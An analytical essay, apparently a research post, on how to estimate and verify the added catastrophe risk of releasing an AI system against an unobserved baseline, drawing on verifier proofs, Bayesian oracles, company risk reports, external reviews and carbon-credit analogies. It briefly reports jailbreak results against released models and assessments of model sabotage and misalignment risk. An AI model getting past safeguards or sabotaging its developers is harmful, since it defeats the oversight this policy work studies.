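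The safe response is to report the range of answers across all compatible models. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives formulas for that range when the analyst knows the probability of every step. Lally and colleagues extend the formulas to probabilities estimated from limited data. But without further assumptions, the range is often wide or even runs from 0 to 1, and it widens as the number of steps grows.

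One assumption that narrows the range is counterfactual stability, which says that a different decision would change the outcome only if it made some other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. In the example above, withholding the system makes a catastrophe less likely. So if no catastrophe happened with the system, stability implies that none would have happened without it. The system then averts no catastrophes, and the chance that an observed catastrophe would have happened anyway is exactly 75%. This is a strong assumption, because the system might also avert some catastrophes, for example by helping researchers design vaccines.

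A forecast of added risk avoids this problem because it needs only the two probabilities, whatever the overlap between them.

### When caution makes a system look safer

Engineers usually handle uncertainty by assuming the worst. Dalrymple and his co-authors include this practice in their definition of guaranteed-safe AI, where the world model should overestimate the system's relevant effects if feasible. This is safe when the limit on risk is absolute. If the true risk is 4.0%, the limit is 4.5% and a cautious model gives 5.0%, the system is rejected. Society loses a useful system but doesn't accept more risk than it wanted.

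The same habit is dangerous when estimating a baseline. In the invented example from the start, catastrophe risk is 4.0% with the system and 3.8% on the status quo trajectory. If an assessor overestimates the danger of a rival system that would take over some of the users, and so puts the baseline at, say, 4.1%, the system appears to lower risk by 0.1 percentage points when it really adds 0.2.

A sound claim therefore needs an upper bound U on the risk with the system and a lower bound L on the risk without it:

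added risk ≤ U(deploy) − L(baseline)

If the assessor can prove only that the risk with the system is at most 4.2% and the baseline risk is at least 3.5%, the proven limit on added risk is 0.7 percentage points. The strongest verifiers in the position paper produce upper bounds on failure, which can establish the first figure but not the second. The second requires proof that the risk would be at least 3.5% even if the developer held back. Zero is always a valid lower bound, but using it makes the limit on added risk the same as the limit on absolute risk.

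If a simulation misses some routes to catastrophe in the baseline, the baseline risk comes out too low and the added risk too high. Incomplete testing of the baseline therefore errs on the side of caution, even though the paper rejects incomplete testing as a way to guarantee safety. An assessor can search the baseline less thoroughly than the world with the system. A developer that wants approval has an incentive to search the baseline more thoroughly instead, so a regulator should check where the developer looked for disasters.

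### Three candidate models

Suppose experts can't agree on a world model and have narrowed the choice to three.

| World model | Risk with the system | Risk in the baseline | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |
| B | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| C | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0.1 points |

If the verifier bounds each world separately, it subtracts the lowest risk without the system (0.8%, from model A) from the highest risk with it (3.0%, from model C), so the added risk could be as high as 2.2 percentage points. If it compares the two worlds within each model, the added risk is at most 0.5 percentage points (from model B).

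This is a known problem in the design of automated decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) considers a company or hospital that wants proof that a new policy will do at least as well as its current one. The standard test compares a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the current one. The paper shows that this test is too conservative, because when the models differ enough, even the current policy can fail when compared with itself. Similarly, in the table, if the developer withholds the system and the verifier bounds each world separately, withholding appears to add up to 2.1 points relative to itself (2.9 minus 0.8).

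Comparing within each model removes this absurdity, but the resulting bound depends on one of the models being right about both worlds. Say governments respond to new dangers quickly in model A and slowly in model C. Actual governments might respond quickly if the developer publicly holds back and slowly if it releases the system to general enthusiasm. Model C would then be right about the world with the system and model A about the baseline, and the true added risk would be 2.2 points. The bound of 0.5 points is valid only if no such combination is missing from the list of models.

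The comparison is also harder to compute. Petrik and his co-authors prove that finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a single fixed policy, so there is probably no method that solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes manageable if the baseline's behaviour is known exactly, which their practical algorithm assumes. They consider this assumption reasonable because a hospital has plenty of data from its current policy. Nobody has data from the next ten years without a given AI system, so an assessor who used this shortcut would be ignoring the main difficulty.

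The choice of baseline can settle a decision when the models disagree about whether a change helps. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also scores a policy by its worst-case improvement over a baseline within each admissible model. If the range of possible effects includes zero, the best rule by that standard is to keep the baseline decision. Suppose the experts add a fourth model in which the system lowers risk by 0.2 points, so that its added risk ranges from −0.2 to 0.5 points. On the same evidence, the rule is to keep withholding the system if withholding is the baseline, but to keep using it if it is already in use and a regulator treats continued use as the baseline.

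### When the model itself is wrong

Formal guarantees, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes, are only as good as the model behind them. Dalrymple's (1 − ε)ⁿ formula from earlier gives a rough idea of what this costs over ten years. At an error chance of 0.01% a day over 3,650 days, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least

(1 − 0.0001)³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 69%

There may therefore be a 31% chance that the model goes wrong at some point, after which the proof no longer limits the risk. If the model gives a risk of 4.0% with the system and 3.8% without it, the modelled difference is 0.2 points, but the true figures could be as far apart as about 35% and zero. The guaranteed limit on added risk is then about 35 points. To reduce the chance of model error to 0.2% over the decade, the experts would need a model that goes wrong only about once in 5,000 years.

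The formula is pessimistic, because most errors in a world model would neither cause nor prevent a catastrophe, and errors that affect both runs equally cancel out. If the model understates the danger of natural pandemics by half a point in both runs, the difference between them is still correct. Petrik and his co-authors expect such cancellation to be common.

A developer can easily make the errors unequal by accident. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on learned world models, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A developer that keeps revising its system until it passes the verifier is optimising in this way. Suppose it tries 100 versions that each add 0.3 points of risk, and the model's estimates have independent random errors of about 0.1 points. The version with the lowest estimate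 will typically appear to add only about 0.05 points and will easily pass a limit of 0.25. Nobody selects the baseline like this, so its errors won't cancel the underestimate that let the system pass.

Wang and colleagues say that the value of testing in a simulated world depends on whether the evaluator is independent enough of the system and whether the simulations cover the relevant conditions. A regulator could therefore keep a second world model that the developer never sees and use it only for the final check.

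### Learning from one world only

Dalrymple's group suggests monitoring an AI system while it runs and disabling it if the world model shows signs of being inaccurate. This is a good safeguard for an absolute bound on risk, but it can make an estimate of added risk worse, because the new observations are only of the world with the system.

Suppose the risk model overstates the risk in both worlds by one percentage point, giving 5.0% with the system and 4.8% without it, when the true figures are 4.0% and 3.8%. The errors cancel, so the added risk of 0.2 points is correct. After the release, observations lead the assessors to correct the figure for the world with the system to 4.0%. If they leave the baseline at 4.8%, the system now appears to lower risk by 0.8 points. They should instead find and correct the shared assumption that caused the error, then run the model again for both worlds.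 But observations after the release can't correct assumptions that apply only to the baseline, such as what a rival would have done with the extra customers.

Even the observed world offers little direct evidence about rare catastrophes. If the risk of a catastrophe over a decade is 4%, there is a 96% chance of seeing none, compared with 98% if the risk is 2%. Someone who initially thought these two risk levels equally likely would still give the 4% level a probability of about 49.5% after a decade without a catastrophe. Assessors would learn more from minor incidents, but they would need a model to relate those to catastrophes.

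Disabling the system doesn't restore the baseline. If a developer withdraws its system after three years, rivals have had three years to learn from it and customers have come to depend on it. The resulting world matches neither of the verifier's original forecasts. The position paper deals with a small version of this problem, in which nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. It recommends a trustworthy backup that brings the car to a safe state, but society has no such backup.

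### Rivals as sets of possible behaviour

The baseline depends heavily on what people do. Dalrymple and his co-authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would be artificial general intelligence. They suggest instead giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

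Bounding risk over a set of possible behaviours works well for absolute risk, where a larger set only makes the bound more cautious. For added risk, it undermines the argument that rivals will release their systems anyway. In the earlier example with two developers, ten-year risk is 1.5% if neither releases, 3.8% if one does and 4.0% if both do. If the rival might either release or hold back, the highest risk with the first developer's system is 4.0% and the lowest risk without it is 1.5%, so the verifier can guarantee only that the release adds at most 2.5 percentage points. Requiring the rival to behave the same way whether or not the first developer releases lowers this bound to 2.3 points, the increase from 1.5% to 3.8% when the rival holds back.

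To prove the 0.2 points the developer would like to report, somebody has to remove "holds back" from the rival's set of possible choices. It may be reasonable to forecast that the rival won't hold back, but the verifier hasn't proved it. An assessor could instead assign probabilities to the rival's choices and get a figure in between, but the guarantee would then depend on those probabilities.

The verifier also knows less about the rival's system than about the one under assessment. The developer can hand over its own system for inspection, including the weights. But much of the danger in the baseline comes from other companies' systems or systems that nobody has built yet, and the verifier can only guess about those.

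### Chaos

A possible objection is that chaotic dynamics prevent any world model from staying accurate for long. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that the most worrying loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible.

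That reply is less convincing for a baseline. An AI carrying out a plan can watch what happens and adjust, while a verifier has to commit to a ten-year forecast at the start. The AI also only needs to predict the world it is acting in.

Chaos also increases the number of simulations needed. As calculated earlier, telling a risk of 4.0% from one of 3.8% takes about 75,000 independent runs of each world. An assessor could try to reduce this number by running the worlds in pairs that share the same random events, such as storms and laboratory accidents. If every catastrophe in the baseline also happened in its paired run with the system, about 2,000 pairs would be enough. But in a chaotic world the paired runs soon diverge, and the number needed rises back towards 75,000. More computing power can solve this problem, but it can't make up for missing knowledge about rivals.

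### Reactions to the verdict

The verifier's decision is part of the baseline world. If a developer shelves a system because a verifier publicly called it dangerous, the future will differ from one in which the developer quietly shelved it for commercial reasons.

Suppose that the risk is 4.0% with the release and 3.8% if the developer quietly withdraws the system, but that a public refusal would lead governments to inspect rival systems and so lower the risk to 3.5%. The system then adds 0.5 points compared with a public refusal, and a regulator with a limit of 0.25 points should refuse it. A verifier that assumed a quiet withdrawal would calculate only 0.2 points and approve the system. The baseline run should therefore assume that the verifier refuses and the developer withholds the system, and include whatever reactions follow.

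Publishing the forecast can also change the baseline risk. If people read that the risk is 3.8% and take precautions, it falls below 3.8%. The published figure is then too high, which again makes the system look safer than it is. To avoid this, a forecaster would have to find a figure that stays correct after people have read it.

### How good the world model would have to be

The position paper grades world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column below applies those levels to a ten-year baseline, which the paper doesn't do.

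| Level | World model | Usefulness for a ten-year baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | There is nothing to run |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | It can run both worlds, but nobody can see why the results differ |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Good enough for estimates if the human models cover rivals and governments |
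| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Experts can dispute each assumption, but can't observe whether it holds |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Suitable for machines and molecules, not for companies' decisions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Too strict for a general-purpose system, since some possible world makes almost any useful output disastrous |

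Dalrymple's group accepts that level 5 cannot be reached for social phenomena and proposes mixing levels, for example by using a stronger model for a system's sensors and a weaker one for its interactions with people. That is sensible for a robot, but in a ten-year baseline the social part accounts for most of the difference between the two worlds, so strong models of the other parts would hardly tighten the bound. The group adds in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because many answers depend on facts about the present state of the world, such as the condition of human cells. For a baseline, those facts would include the private plans of rival companies.

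Other researchers are also cautious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that individual cases can contain more information than a fixed formal system can describe, and that this limits every sound verification system, however much computing power it has. This limit is less worrying here than a wrong baseline, because a verifier that fails to find a proof will err on the side of refusing.

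The best defence of the approach comes from Dalrymple and his co-authors, who argue that any strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world and that a formal model only makes them explicit. A company that says its rivals would have released something similar is also making an assumption about a world nobody will observe. At level 2 or 3, a critic could at least find that assumption in the model, change it and see how much the result changes.

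### A committee of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way for a verifier to bound harm when nobody knows which world model is right. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, and one of whom is right. If the verifier uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true probability.

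Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method has to decide which ones sit on the committee:

1. Give each theory a prior probability.
2. Update the probabilities as observations arrive, using Bayes' rule.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
4. Take the highest probability of harm among the theories kept, and block the action if it exceeds the limit.

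The researchers prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays on the committee throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. If that prior is one in a thousand and the verifier wants 95% confidence (δ = 5%), α must be below one in 20,000. With α that low, the committee will include some very implausible theories, and any of them can raise the bound.

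The proof requires only that the true theory is on the committee, so it also works for quantities other than harm. The verifier could calculate the added risk under each theory and take the largest result. This is the within-model comparison from the three-model example, with a rule for choosing which models to include.

The second step is the difficult one. Bengio's group discusses two theories that make the same predictions about everything observed so far but differ on whether the record shows harm or only what someone recorded as harm. While the recording works properly, no observation favours either theory, so their relative odds don't change. If theories differ only on the baseline, their relative odds never change at all. Suppose two theories describe the world with the system identically, with a risk of 4.0%, but the baseline risk is 3.8% under the first and 3.0% under the second.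 Even if the first is right, a century of observation after the release won't rule out the second, so the cautious bound on added risk will stay at 1.0 percentage point instead of falling to 0.2.

Some evidence about the baseline exists. When Anthropic suspended two of its models, people could see how rivals and customers responded. A theory that predicted the wrong response should lose probability. But such episodes are short and reveal little about what a rival would do over ten years.

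Bengio and colleagues tested their method on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with uncertain rewards. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. The rewards had 1,024 possible settings, and the verifier could consider all of them. With α close to zero, the verifier rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, it rarely intervened and the agent often died. At values in between, the method did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer.

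This is a much easier problem than bounding added risk. The true theory was on the list from the start, and if the verifier rejected every option, the game ended without an explosion. The baseline therefore carried no risk, and excessive caution only reduced reward. By contrast, a verifier that rejects an AI system leaves the world with the baseline risk, which is 3.8% in the running example.

The researchers' open problems include controlling excessive caution, finding the relevant theories efficiently, and correcting for errors in the estimates. They also hope to replace complete theories with partial ones, so that the method no longer depends on a single theory that describes everything correctly. That would be the most valuable advance for forecasting the whole world over ten years.

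### What a verifier can still prove

Proofs are most realistic in narrow domains that people already understand. Under the criteria in ARIA's 2024 thesis, scientists should broadly agree about how the domain works and be able to measure it, and small differences in starting conditions shouldn't make predictions unreliable. A decade of competition between AI companies meets none of these criteria. The thesis's candidates included electricity grids and telephone networks, and in the 2026 version Ammann makes cybersecurity the initial focus.

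Some absolute bounds also limit added risk, without anyone having to estimate a baseline or forecast what rivals will do. Dalrymple's group thinks it is feasible to build DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Suppose a verifier proves that such a machine has at most a 0.001% chance of making one of them within ten years. Baseline risk can't be below zero, so the machine adds at most 0.001 percentage points of risk through that route, relative to any of the four baselines.

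The same reasoning is of little use for a general-purpose system. If the proven bound covers catastrophes from every cause, it can't be lower than the risk that already exists, so a bound of 4.0% shows only that the system adds no more than 4.0 percentage points.

Short horizons help because the model has less time to go wrong. If the chance of error is 0.01% a day, model error contributes about 0.01 points on the first day and 0.2 points after 20 days, which is the whole difference in the running example. But small increases can add up across a series of short guarantees, as they can with any moving baseline. A grid controller that provably adds no more than 0.001 points a week could add about 0.5 points over ten years.

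For longer horizons, a verifier can prove conditional claims. In the earlier example of risk brought forward, a capability carried a hazard of 0.4 points a year and rivals were four months behind. A verifier could prove that the release adds at most 0.14 points if those two figures are right and a second system adds nothing to the hazard. Dalrymple and his co-authors say that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state every assumption behind their safety claims, so that a regulator can challenge it. A regulator who thinks the rivals are seven months behind could put in that figure and get a limit of 0.24 points from the same proof.

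## How far outsiders can check a net-risk claim

Developers make most net-risk claims themselves, using information that regulators, researchers and the public often lack. A verifier may prove that a release adds at most 0.14 points of risk if rivals are four months behind, but someone still has to check whether rivals are that far behind.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose a developer says its new system adds almost no catastrophe risk because a rival already offers something equally dangerous with weaker safeguards. The table splits this claim into five parts and shows how well outsiders could check each one.

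| Part of the claim | How an outsider could check it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own capabilities and safeguards | Test the system before release, with the developer's help | Good, given enough access |
| The rival's capabilities | Test the rival's product, or download the model if its weights are open | Fair, but unreleased systems stay out of reach |
| The rival's safeguards | Try to get past them | Fair for open models, poor for closed ones |
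| The forecast of what others will do | Wait and compare it with events | Poor, because events test only the forecast for the course the developer took |
| The step from all this to a probability of catastrophe | Compare it with other experts' estimates and with minor incidents | Very poor |

The low grades matter only if the claim depends on the parts that received them. If testers establish that a system can't help anyone build a weapon, it adds little risk by that route, whatever rivals are doing. Outsiders can therefore check a claim that a system isn't dangerous much better than a claim that it is dangerous but makes no difference to overall risk.

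Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because an assessor can compare two situations without knowing how likely a catastrophe is in either. This is true of an uplift trial, which has a control group, but less so when the baseline is a competitor's system, because the assessor then has to understand two companies' systems.

### Three steps for comparing with a competitor

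Before a company lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's, Williams and colleagues say, it has to take three steps:

1. Determine whether the competitor's model has passed a threshold for dangerous capabilities.
2. Determine whether that model has equivalent safeguards.
3. Determine that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

They found that no company's safety framework explains how it would do this.

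At step 1, a company may overestimate the competitor's model. Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having established that the model needed them, and explained that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. A company judging a competitor's model has to rely on published test results and press releases, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

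At step 2, the danger is underestimating the competitor's safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who talks to a model can't see every measure its developer took before releasing it. Two companies may also protect equally well in different ways, for example if one filters answers and the other trains the model to refuse. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work.

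Step 3 requires defining a meaningful increase and deciding which safeguards to reduce and by how much. It also depends on the conditions discussed earlier, such as whether misusers know about the competitor's system. Bias can affect all three steps, since a company under commercial pressure may overrate its own safeguards and underrate a competitor's.

In the earlier example, the developer's safeguards stopped 95 of the 100 people a year who wanted help with a weapon, but all 100 could get the same help from a rival. Suppose the developer is wrong at step 1 and the rival's system is useless for weapons. Dropping the safeguards then raises the number who get help from 5 to 100. If the developer is wrong at step 2 and the rival's safeguards stop 90% of people, the number rises from about 15 to 100, assuming everyone tries both systems and the two systems' safeguards work independently of each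 other.

A company that is 80% sure of its facts, and thinks the rival's system is useless for weapons if those facts are wrong, should expect to help 19 more people a year (20% of 95). If it errs in the other direction, it only keeps safeguards it didn't need. Lowering safeguards should therefore require evidence that makes the company's facts much more than probable.

### What access allows

Some of these errors become less likely when companies cooperate. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse much more readily than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did.

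The tests are useful evidence about how the models behave. But because the companies had relaxed some safeguards, the tests showed less about how well the finished products would stop someone trying to misuse them. OpenAI also cautioned that exact comparisons would be unfair, since each company knew its own models much better.

Governments can test a rival's model without the developer's consent if the weights are public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran them on its own servers, and published its evaluation in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

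An American developer could cite CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models as evidence that a rival has weaker safeguards. It would still have to show that the answers were good enough to help someone do serious harm, because a model can comply with a request and get the chemistry wrong. CAISI is also part of the US government, and American companies' models did better in its tests. Anyone who distrusts the result can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the tests, which isn't possible with a closed model.

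### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. For each threat, Anthropic analyses the risk that remains after its safeguards. It also gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own marginal contribution is small.

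Anthropic must add a comparison with competitors only if it has determined that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then report what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how this affected its assessment, and the benefits of continuing.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve each report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part of its board. These extra approvals make the decision more accountable, but they don't give anyone new evidence about competitors.

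External review is required only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions and publish their view of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions.

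Williams and Freund value Anthropic's reports because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they note that the conditions for independent review are narrow, so Anthropic will for now be "grading its own homework". Even a full review would help least with the comparison to competitors, because reviewers would see Anthropic's confidential information but not theirs.

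### The February 2026 report and its reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under this policy, covers four threats. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by its own models and from the production of known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty.

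The baseline for marginal risk is the risk from other developers' systems. Anthropic also assesses what it calls absolute risk, the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. That industry is hypothetical, so this isn't absolute risk in the usual sense, but the test is useful because a company can't pass it by comparing itself with a careless rival.

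For both kinds of weapons, Anthropic believes the same rating applies to marginal and absolute risk. This makes the marginal claim easier to check. If the risk would be very low with every developer behaving like Anthropic, Anthropic's own systems directly add very little risk, and an outsider can concentrate on those systems.

The evidence for the weapons ratings mostly concerns Anthropic's own models and safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic reported learning of no publicly known universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole subject, since it upgraded its filters in May 2025. For novel weapons, the evidence was mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about engineering harmless organisms, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. But when experts in a trial had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, they averaged 5.6 critical failures, above the minimum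 of 1.8 that Anthropic needed to rule out dangerous help. Given access, outsiders could repeat such tests or argue that they are poor stand-ins for real weapons work.

The ratings leave out one of the main ways a developer can add risk, which is by helping other developers advance faster. Anthropic acknowledges in a separate section that its models may do this. It calls the factors involved "meaningful caveats" and says it isn't obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers risk overall. In the earlier example of risk brought forward, the effect on rivals accounted for about two thirds of the 0.40 points that a release added, so the omitted effect could matter more than everything the ratings include.

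Anthropic concludes that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticized an earlier version of Anthropic's policy because the company had published no quantified estimate of the risk it causes, weighed against the risk it reduces. That criticism still applies, because the February report lists benefits such as security practices that other companies can copy, but the conclusion contains no numbers.

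METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. For a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received an unredacted version. METR also reviewed Anthropic's later revision of that report, so a developer's case can change during a review.

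METR was less satisfied with the February report's section on automated research. METR (2026), which also drew on non-public material, agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, repeats the finding. Readers of the February report alone would therefore have had to take a probably correct conclusion partly on trust.

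### A gap in the filters

These METR reviews covered sabotage and automated research, but a serious error concerned the section on known weapons. Anthropic disclosed in its next report, in August 2026, that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

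In its February report, published nine months into this period, Anthropic described regular tests to confirm that its filters blocked the same content on its own platform as on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A reviewer with enough access might have asked how else people could reach the models. Anthropic overestimated its safeguards, and a competitor that relied on the report to judge them would have done the same.

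In August, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, and thinks it should next time.

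### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed and Altman promised to admit might find such a gap sooner, because they would have an employee's access and could look for information left out of reports. They would help most with claims about a company's own capabilities and safeguards.

But access isn't enough. Anthropic's own staff missed the gap for months, even though the policy then required the company to share unredacted Risk Reports with everyone who had regular clearance. Evaluators would also need enough time, freedom to publish, and an employer that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

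Evaluators in one company still can't see what its competitors are doing, but an organisation with people in several companies could compare those companies. METR has done something similar. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published.

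Such an organisation could confirm that one company's safeguards are stronger than another's without disclosing the details of either. If a rival took part, outsiders could rely on much better evidence about its capabilities and safeguards. But a careless rival, which has the most influence on a competitor baseline, also has the least reason to let evaluators in.

### Forest carbon credits

Carbon markets have for years used baselines that nobody observes. The developer of a forest-conservation project forecasts how much deforestation would happen without the project. It then sells credits for the difference between the forecast and actual deforestation, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. A higher forecast means more credits to sell, so developers have a reason to exaggerate the baseline.

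In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (Science, 2023), West and colleagues checked 26 forest conservation projects in six countries. For each project, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of areas that had no project but resembled the site and had similar deforestation before the project began. They used later deforestation in those areas as the baseline.

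Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. The researchers had enough information to compare credits for 18 of the projects. The developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers attributed only 5.4 million, about 6%, to real reductions.

Mitchard and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, objecting to the control areas, the satellite data and some of the calculations. In an earlier, more favourable study, Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) compared plots inside 40 projects with similar plots outside and estimated that the projects had cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years.

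A project can reduce deforestation and still sell far too many credits. Suppose similar land without a project loses 20 hectares, the project's land loses 11, and its developer had forecast a loss of 100 without the project. The project has saved 9 hectares, almost half of what would have been lost, but its developer gets credit for 89. How much the real projects exaggerated is still disputed, but both sides can cite satellite images of land without a project.

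### Why catastrophe claims are harder to check

An assessor of catastrophe risk has no second world without the AI system to use as a control. West and colleagues had controls and could compare many forest projects. Forests also lose trees every year, while the assessor may see no catastrophe for decades.

Suppose a developer puts catastrophe risk at 4.0% with its system and 3.8% on the status quo trajectory, but the true risk on that trajectory is 0.7%. The system then adds 3.3 percentage points instead of 0.2, an error of about the same proportion as the one West and colleagues found. As with the two theories discussed earlier, observing the world with the system wouldn't reveal the error, because the error is only in the baseline.

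If a company launches a product in one country months before launching it in another, researchers could compare smaller harms, such as fraud or hacking, in the two. But an engineered pandemic would spread to both countries, and researchers would need a further model to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a rise in fraud.

A developer's risk estimate is difficult to check even when no baseline is involved. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator who assesses a drug for liver damage already knows what liver damage is and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts can't list all the disasters whose probabilities they should estimate, and people tend to infer future risks from past experience. An outsider could therefore check every scenario in a developer's estimate and still miss an important one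 that the developer left out.

### Registering a baseline in advance

A developer that chooses its baseline after seeing its results can pick the one that makes its system look safest. In the invented example from the beginning, the added risk was between −0.5 and 2.5 points, depending on which of the four baselines was used. Medical researchers limit a similar problem by registering a trial's main outcome before the trial starts. An AI developer could likewise register its baseline with a regulator before testing a new system. The registration should state the time horizon, which rival systems are included, when the developer expects new ones to appear, and how rivals would respond if the developer held back.

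Publishing the baseline forecast in advance would expose later changes to it but wouldn't make it correct. Developers of forest projects published their baselines in design documents, and West and colleagues concluded that those baselines were far too high.

### Scoring forecasts along the way

Some parts of a baseline are forecasts that outsiders can check within months. Suppose a developer gives a 90% probability to each of 20 statements such as "an open model will match our system in biology within four months". If those probabilities are accurate, about 18 of the statements should come true. If the statements are also independent, the chance that 12 or fewer come true is less than one in a thousand. If only 12 come true, a regulator should give the developer's next forecast less weight.

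A Brier score summarises such a record. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With 18 correct statements the developer scores 0.09, and with 12 it scores 0.33. It would have scored 0.25 by giving every statement a probability of 50%.

Outsiders could score one of Anthropic's forecasts by searching for public jailbreaks. In 2025, the company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10–20% of days. In its own assessment the following February, it reported that it knew of none in more than six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix jailbreaks found privately.

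Nobody can score ratings such as "very low" and "low" in this way. When Anthropic moved its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell whether the estimated risk had doubled or risen tenfold. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numbers even if they are guesses, and cite NASA as an organisation that frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

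Scoring can test only predictions about what a developer actually does, and more numbers won't change that. If a developer predicts that rivals will catch up in four months if it releases a system and seven months if it doesn't, and then releases the system, only the first prediction can be tested. A regulator could learn something by delaying some releases at random for a few weeks and seeing whether rivals took longer to catch up. With enough releases, this might reveal a large effect, but it would show little about how rivals would respond to a delay of several years.

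### A baseline from someone else

An outside body could also choose the baseline. Carpenter and colleagues describe how this works in American terrorism insurance, where insurers must estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One 2024 scenario was a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Because the insurers all use the same scenarios, their estimates are comparable and none of them can pick an easy case. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write detailed scenarios and independent insurance underwriters to assign the probabilities and losses.

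A regulator could apply the same idea to added risk by publishing one status quo trajectory every few months for all developers to use. Developers could then no longer exaggerate the danger from their rivals. The regulator should publish a second trajectory in which it refuses the releases it has the power to refuse, to avoid taking its own future approvals for granted.

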